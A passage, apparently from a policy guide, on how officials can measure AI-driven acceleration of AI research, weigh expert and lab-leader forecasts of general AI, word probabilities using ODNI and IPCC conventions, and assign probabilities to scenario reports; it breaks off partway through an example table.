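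The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Because the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Officials who attach duties to such a threshold should say in advance whether the duty begins when the central estimate reaches it or when crossing it becomes plausible.

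News reports tend to leave out the limits of such findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding covered only well-specified tasks. An official could write instead: "METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks AI caused most of the change, but we have not seen most of its evidence. We would revise this finding if the speed-up disappeared on new benchmarks or if faster growth in research compute explained it."

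### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly during the period of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

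In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve successor systems.

These statements may not conflict. AI can do a large part of the work while progress continues at its old rate, if each improvement has become harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant the pace of Google's model releases, which can speed up while the index does not. Or the situation may have changed within two months. Citing only the interview as proof of acceleration would exaggerate AI's effect, and citing only the October statement as proof that AI makes no difference would dismiss it. The October statement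 deserves more weight about speed because it refers to a measured trend, though Google DeepMind made the measurement itself. An official should print both statements with their dates and ask for the index scores since October.

A steady rate of progress at Google DeepMind does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because the two companies may use AI differently and they measure progress on different indexes.

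### Which measures bear on the question

Companies most often publish the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's code at more than 80% as of May 2026. Such a share shows how widely staff use AI, but it is weak evidence of faster research, as Google DeepMind's steady index shows. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, then even cutting that time to zero would let the researcher finish projects only 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, times as fast. AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have written.

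The share of changes that need human steering is more informative, because it shows whether AI can handle work from start to finish. Google DeepMind's 88% implies that AI completed about 12% of changes without a person steering or contributing. But this measure counts a corrected spelling the same as a new training method. An official should ask for separate figures for routine maintenance and research. They should also ask what share of the unsupervised changes staff later had to undo.

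Output per researcher is a more relevant figure, but it is hard to measure. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trial of developers' speed with and without AI had become unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Outside a trial, output per researcher can rise simply because each researcher has more computing power for experiments.

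The most direct measure would be the training compute a developer needs each quarter to match a fixed older model's score on a fixed set of private tests. If that amount starts to fall faster while staff numbers and research compute grow at their old rates, AI assistance becomes the leading explanation. Developers could calculate this from records they already keep, but they are reluctant to publish it because it would show competitors how good their methods are. A government body will therefore probably have to collect it in confidence and publish only the trend.

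## Asking experts and reporting their forecasts

Tests and figures on computing power don't show when general AI will arrive, so officials often ask experts for a date. A survey can measure what experts think and how much they disagree, but even a survey of thousands can't establish the date, because they can all share the same mistake.

A larger sample doesn't fix this. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, and the margin of error around its average forecast shrank. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers had not moved closer to agreement. The margin shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion. An official who printed it as the margin of error on the arrival date would greatly overstate what anyone knows.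 A University College London team interpreted its own survey of over 4,000 AI researchers more cautiously. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the value of the answers lay in what they revealed about researchers' worries, not "in their predictive power".

### Two wordings, about 70 years apart

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal to take a survey. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, checked whether people with unusual views were more likely to respond, and found no bias large enough to change the results much.

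AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers one of two versions of nearly the same question. In one, 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and in the other, 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

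The date for occupations should not be later, because occupations consist of tasks. Yet the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well lead respondents to give a later date for all jobs.

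Respondents may also have given the question little thought. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether they really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then make little use of it for generations. Fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. In the task version, the forecast probability reached 50% in 2057 (34 years away) with fixed years and in 2040 (17 years away) with fixed probabilities.

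Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the task and occupation versions of the question and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a better summary than either median, but combining the versions treats a contradiction in the answers as ordinary uncertainty.

An official could err toward either dismissal or hype when reporting this survey. "Experts expect full automation in the next century" is dismissive because it leaves out the task version. An official who reports that "experts see a 10% chance that machines will outperform us at everything by 2027" is hyping the result by omitting the occupation version, where the 10% date was 2037. Both versions also include physical work such as surgery, so neither forecast is a date for general AI in the usual sense of cognitive work.

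### What became of the predictions

The forecast for tasks moved only one year closer between 2016 and 2022, but 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Researchers were probably reacting to events more than foreseeing them.

Their predictions about mathematics have been the least accurate. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the median estimate for solving a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven,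 the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which AI agents had found (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

Slow publication makes these surveys even less useful. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, said that the December 2024 results were still on their way (in a discussion started by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025. An official who cites it as evidence from 2025 is reporting opinions that researchers held before the first reasoning models appeared.

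### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to see. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

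Under the panel's definition of general AI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same results gives a different definition, under which a system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Because the footnote sets a higher standard of performance but is less strict about the range of tasks, an official should confirm which wording the panel saw.

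The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The "if" in the 50% forecast for 2050 is easy to overlook. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

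The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement among experts. In the panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across all questions. If that also holds for this question, the range containing the middle half of the whole panel's probability is about 37 years wide (26 × √2) rather than 26.

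Two of the experts' other answers are hard to reconcile. They forecast that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies doubling only every 29 to 39 months after 2026. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their answers. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours to its chart.

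The panel's opinion also serves as the test of whether general AI has arrived, since no recognized authority will announce it. This is reasonable, but it means forecasters are predicting what other people will say, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. Experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different claims, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that "rapid" won't be the most popular of the three options. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected.

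Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expect general AI sooner. A two-year review of *Situational Awareness*, one analyst's predictions, gives their February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, based on about 2,000 forecasters. The Metaculus median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so it doesn't always move earlier. The same review lists the AI Impacts survey's median as 2040, but Grace and colleagues report 2047. The fixed-probabilities version alone gives 2040. An official should take such numbers from the original survey rather than from a table that compares forecasters.

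The most recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Surpassing them means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

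| Forecasters | Date | Event | 50% point | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | October 2023 | The same for every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that general AI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
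| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | General AI, as the platform defines it | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI surpasses human AI researchers | 2027 | Not given |

The November forecasts also have a common source. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people reconsidered their dates after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these forecasts will be wrong together, so an official should not count them as separate confirmations.

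News reports can also make an old forecast look new. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported a change that Kokotajlo had made in January. By April, the group's forecasts were already moving earlier again, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had explained.

Some surveys of researchers don't ask when general AI will arrive. Voss cites one from March 2025 in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. That is a judgement about one method, and official reports since the 1960s have mistakenly treated such judgements as forecasts for the whole field. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.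 This is a view about policy, and people who expect general AI at very different times could share it.

### How past forecasts scored

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. A forecaster who had given this a 10% chance would score 0.81, and one who had given it 60% would score 0.16. One event can't show who forecasts well, because even a good forecaster's 10% chances come true a tenth of the time.

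The Olympiad result is the only success among five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. All four were too early. But the site picks the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and it marks a forecast as wrong whether it is a few months or decades early.

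Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, found the opposite error when he scored more ordinary forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

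These misses are correlated. When AI improves faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue are all too low, so ten misses may reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress. The panel did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

A forecast that proves too fast can still be closer to the truth than a cautious one. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, described a very rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, but they had made enough numerical predictions for others to check it.

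These results are a reason to think the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050 is too late, though they can't show by how much. An official could write: "In spring 2026, the median expert on a large forecasting panel thought general AI had an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and that, if it did, it would most likely arrive around the middle of the century. The panel has underestimated AI's recent progress on mathematics and programming tests, so we give more weight to earlier dates than the median expert did. We would drop this adjustment if AI fell short of the panel's next set of one-year forecasts."

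### Forecasts from laboratory leaders

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects general AI within two to three years. He defines general AI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

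Legg's forecast differs from the LEAP panel's partly because they define the target differently. Legg's minimal AGI has to match what people can typically do, whereas the panel's system has to beat strong professionals in every desk job. Definitions can't explain why Hassabis's forecast differs from the panel's, because his target is about as demanding as theirs. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings.

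There is a good case for giving these leaders' forecasts extra weight. They see unreleased models and internal data, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that progress can accelerate without showing up in public releases. Their recent forecasts have also been more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, a smaller error than most other groups made.

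Some insiders have also taken positions that run against their financial interest. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow it. Employees who hold shares in a developer have little to gain from a slowdown, although a rule that slowed every company equally might benefit the company that was ahead.

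However, Hassabis and Legg work for a company that needs investors, customers and talented staff to believe general AI is near. Leaders of AI companies also made three of the four failed predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger. Hassabis and Legg lead the same laboratory and see much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds little. Journalists also tend to quote the boldest leaders. Tech Brew (2025) quotes a team that surveyed AI researchers and complained that "a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views.

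Company leaders' private knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next year or so, when today's unreleased models will reach the public, and less useful for predicting obstacles that nobody has met yet. An official should give a leader extra weight on what the company's own models will do within a year, and ask for the supporting data. On the date of general AI, the official should count the leader as one expert with a declared interest. Todd's correction, which makes a forecast up to three times as long, would turn Hassabis's two to three years into a range from 2028 to 2035. But that correction comes from short-range forecasts and may not hold for longer ones.

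### A protocol for an official survey

1. Draw names at random from published lists, and don't rely on volunteers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. AI researchers had given 5% on a similar question. Include academic researchers, company staff, specialists in the jobs AI might do, and forecasters with a scored record. Report each group separately, because company staff and academics gave different views in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). At a 15% response rate, 100 answers from a group take about 670 invitations.

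2. Fix the definition before the survey begins and print it in full beside every result. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, as Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out. That report grades its own predictions every year (two right, five partly right and three wrong last time), but nobody will be able to grade this one fairly. If a later survey changes the definition, ask half the sample the old question.

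3. Ask every important question in two ways and assign the versions at random. For general AI, one half of the sample should answer about tasks and the other about occupations, with the same introduction. Within each half, some people should give years and others probabilities. Publish all four results. If they differ by decades, say so in the summary and don't give a single date.

4. Ask for probabilities by fixed dates, such as the end of 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2050, and for the chance that general AI won't arrive before 2100. Show people the rate of progress that their answers imply and let them revise. This would have alerted the LEAP experts to the slowdown hidden in their forecasts for METR's tests.

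5. Have respondents declare the same interests as the report's authors. Publish the totals and give the results with and without people who have a financial interest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets a good example by publishing its entry criteria and the experts' backgrounds. Readers can see that only nine reported working for a frontier AI company and only 17 came from Asia.

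6. Publish every answer without names, along with a chart of the whole distribution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, 46% expected a few actors to control frontier AI in 2035 and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Few experts were in between, so an average would have described almost nobody. Let some respondents check the summary before it appears. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that a LEAP blog post left out important detail from the full report.

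7. Include at least ten questions that will have answers within a year, spread across several fields, and name the person who will judge them. Publish each group's Brier scores before the next survey. Use them to decide how much weight each group's longer forecasts deserve, and choose the weighting rule before seeing those forecasts.

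## Stating confidence, disagreement and scenarios

The wording of a sound forecast can still mislead. An official who writes that general AI is "likely" by 2035 may mean a 55% or a 95% chance, and the reader can't tell whether the estimate comes from years of measurements or from a guess. US intelligence agencies and climate scientists have written rules to deal with this problem, and a report on general AI can borrow from those rules.

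### Two official vocabularies

American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203. It exists partly because of the badly flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which used the language of confidence without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the 2007 version of the directive was the first to require them to express it.

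The IPCC's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) ties each likelihood term to a range of probabilities, as the intelligence directive does, but the ranges differ.

| ODNI term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
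| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| **Likely** | **55–80%** | **Likely** | **66–100%** |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. At 85%, the analyst would write "very likely" and the scientist "likely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". An official who quotes both kinds of judgement should convert them to numbers first.

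Both vocabularies separate how probable a statement is (likelihood) from how good the evidence for it is (confidence). If a coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the likelihood of heads is 50%, and confidence in that number is high. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best guess, but confidence is low and 20 tosses could change the estimate a lot.

IPCC authors base their confidence on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Higher ratings support more confidence, on a scale of five levels from "very low" to "very high", but there is no fixed formula. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when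 they mean they don't know.

A report can reasonably state high confidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every few months. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have both measured rapid doubling on partly separate tasks, and even critics of METR's chart mostly accept that the trend is steep. The claim that the doubling will continue until 2030 has much weaker support, and experts disagree about it, so an IPCC author would probably label it "limited evidence, low agreement".

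The two sets of rules would probably lead to different reports on when general AI might arrive. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally expect high confidence before authors state the probability of an event, so an IPCC-style panel might give no probability. ODNI tells analysts to state the likelihood of their major judgements, explain their confidence separately, and not avoid hard judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A legislature deciding whether to spend money needs a probability, so the ODNI rule suits it better. IPCC-style ratings are still worth including because they show why confidence is low.

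ODNI also bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers of "We have high confidence that general AI is unlikely by 2028" may blend the two into one vague impression of certainty. Stating the likelihood in one sentence and the confidence level in another avoids this.

A related IPCC rule applies to findings that depend on other findings. Suppose authors think there is a 30% chance that AI will take over most AI research by a certain date, and an 80% chance that progress would speed up sharply if it did. Printing only the 80% would overstate the chance of a speed-up by this route, because the chance of both events is 24% (0.3 × 0.8). If the report gave only the 24%, readers wouldn't learn how likely the speed-up would be once AI had taken over the research. Authors should print both numbers and the condition.

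Written rules don't guarantee good practice. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst had written or edited used the ODNI framework. The analyst finds its seven bands too fine and proposes four. This is one person's experience, but it suggests a government body should have an editor check every probability word before publication. *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied that body's scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement can amount to little more than "we think that".

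### How readers misread probability words

Defining probability words in a table doesn't help much. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability it was meant to convey. One group could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. In that group, only 16.4% gave a range for "likely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's, and 6% did so for "very likely". Among people who never saw the table, the figures were 7.7% and 3.1%.

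This test was strict, since a reader who set the lower limit for "likely" at 60% failed it. About 70% of the group with the table were partly right about that word. But readers' best estimates were also often wrong, and consistently too close to the middle of the scale. They took "very likely" to mean something less probable than intended, and "very unlikely" something more probable.

Readers tend to take phrases like these as less extreme than the authors meant, so accurate sentences in a report on general AI could produce both hype and dismissal. Readers will tend to imagine too high a chance if the authors write that general AI is "very unlikely" by the end of 2027, and too low a chance if they write that AI is "very likely" to complete week-long programming projects by then.

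The best remedy researchers have found is to print the numbers next to the word every time. In a later experiment by Budescu's team, 40% of interpretations were consistent with the IPCC's definitions when the numbers were in the sentence, compared with 27% when readers had only a link to the table. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues point out in *Verbal probabilities* that readers given the link clicked it about one time in eight. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may be unable to suppress their own views about climate when they estimate what the authors meant. Readers with strong views about AI may have the same difficulty.

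Wintle and colleagues then tested the ODNI terms on 924 members of the public, using sentences from real US intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the directive says 5–20%, shares 10 points of a combined 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 66% when the numbers stood in brackets after the word and 32% when there were no numbers. Neither a link to the table nor a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped substantially. Wintle's team, like Budescu's, found that readers use numbers only if they don't have to look for them. The 66% can't be compared with the 40% from Budescu's experiment, because the two teams scored the answers differently.

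The benefit of adding numbers to probability words seems to hold across languages and countries. Fordham University reports that in an international study, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. Those words matter most in a report on general AI, where policy may depend on a small chance of a very large change.

Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to let authors narrow the range printed beside a term such as "likely" when their evidence allows it. An author with good data could then write "likely (65–75%)" instead of using the term's full range. Stating both sides of a probability also helps, because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. For example, writing "We put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 20%, and the chance that it arrives later or never at 80%" makes it harder for enthusiasts and sceptics to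 quote only the half that suits them.

### Four official outlooks and their missing probabilities

Recent official texts on the future of AI mostly avoid probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which the OECD published in February, describes four scenarios: "Progress Stalls", "Progress Slows", "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates". In the first, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. In the last, AI matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities. Hobbs and colleagues call all four plausible and decline to give probabilities because the future is too uncertain. The text is a working paper, so officials shouldn't cite it as the OECD's position.

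To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's time horizons to mid-2030. These horizons measure the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software task length in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The length doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
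| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The British Government Office for Science published its own set of five scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. They are grouped by how capable AI is in 2030. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The report does not estimate how likely each scenario is, which it describes as "outside the scope of this report".

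In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the field is advancing rapidly toward networks of AI agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". A later list gives short-term, medium-term and long-term stages, the last of which includes self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology. The panel described these trajectories as "possible" in the list's heading but omitted the word from its main takeaway. It gave no date, probability or level of confidence for any stage. A reader can't tell whether "ultimately" means 2028 or 2080, so no event could show that the panel was wrong.

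The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a range of possibilities for AI progress up to 2030, from a slowdown or plateau to a dramatic acceleration, rather than a single forecast.

The similar conclusions should not count as four independent confirmations, because the sources share contributors. One of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed was Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. They also interviewed a member of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped write the British scenarios.

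### The OECD's lowest scenario after one year

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, so their "Progress Stalls" scenario can already be compared with later results. In that scenario, AI in 2030 is still limited to software tasks that take four hours. METR's estimates passed that limit before the paper was published, reaching about five hours by December 2025 and 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for the February estimate was above four hours. By November, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about ten times the scenario's limit.

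Astra has also roughly reached the 2030 figure for "Progress Slows", which is two days. The paper appears to use 24-hour days, because GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, doubled eight times, is about 24 such days. Two days would then be 48 hours of work, compared with about 40 for Astra. This comparison is less secure than the one with the four-hour limit because METR measured Astra on its newer tasks.

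Mathematics has changed as much. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but struggle with novel problems. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the paper's cut-off date.

Parts of the scenario may still hold. It describes AI that learns few new skills after training and robots that need controlled surroundings, and results in programming and mathematics are little evidence about either. Progress could still stall, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. But even a plateau that begins now would leave governments with much more capable systems than the scenario describes, so an official who uses "Progress Stalls" unchanged as the cautious case is planning for weaker AI than already exists.

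The British scenarios assume more progress in their slowest case. The Government Office for Science assumed that even then, systems would become substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, and that in 2030 AI would support scientific discoveries but be unable to drive breakthroughs on its own. The Navier–Stokes result came three months later. An official could argue that it was not an autonomous breakthrough, because people chose the problem and a computer could check the answer. Even so, the description of the slowest case at least needs rewording for mathematics.

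### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

The Government Office for Science defends the use of scenarios by arguing that some uncertainty is too deep for more data or calculation to resolve. A department can test a plan against all five scenarios and keep the parts that work in each, without first agreeing on which is most likely. If it is given a probability that looks precise but rests on little evidence, it could stop testing too early.

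Detailed stories also can't have meaningful probabilities. "Slow Burn" includes a market correction in 2028, populist parties that campaign against AI and large numbers of young people who depend on AI companions. If a story has six independent details, each with a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all six do is under 2%, even if the general picture is right. The British scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing in response, so any probability would be conditional on an unlikely assumption.

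These are good reasons not to assign probabilities to the stories, but they don't apply to the level of AI capability, which is the subject of a report on general AI. The British scenarios fall into three levels of capability, and authors could estimate the chance of each by 2030 as they would for any other forecast.

Leaving out those numbers makes scenarios less useful for decisions and easier to misread. In the earlier example, whether the Secretary should build a secure site depended on whether the chance of general AI was above 10%, which can't be determined from a set of plausible scenarios. Readers may then supply their own numbers by counting scenarios. Three of the five British scenarios have AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which a hurried minister could take for a 60% chance of general AI. Counting would also give "Progress Accelerates", one of four scenarios,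 a 25% chance and "Take-Off", one of five, a 20% chance, but the difference would reflect only how many scenarios the two teams decided to write.

The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected AI performance in 2030 to be in line with the "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" scenarios. This appears late in the paper, and the executive summary includes only the finding that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios. A minister who reads only the summary would have no reason to think a stall less likely than steady progress.

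Most importantly, a report can lower a scenario's probability when the facts change only if it gave one to begin with. The numbers in this table are invented to show how an update works. The second column shows the probability assigned to each scenario in October 2025. The third shows the probability that AI would reach week-long software tasks by the end of 2026 if that scenario were true. Multiplying the two for each scenario and dividing by the sum of these products (0.261) gives the scenario's new probability.

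| Scenario | Before | Chance of the 2026 result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
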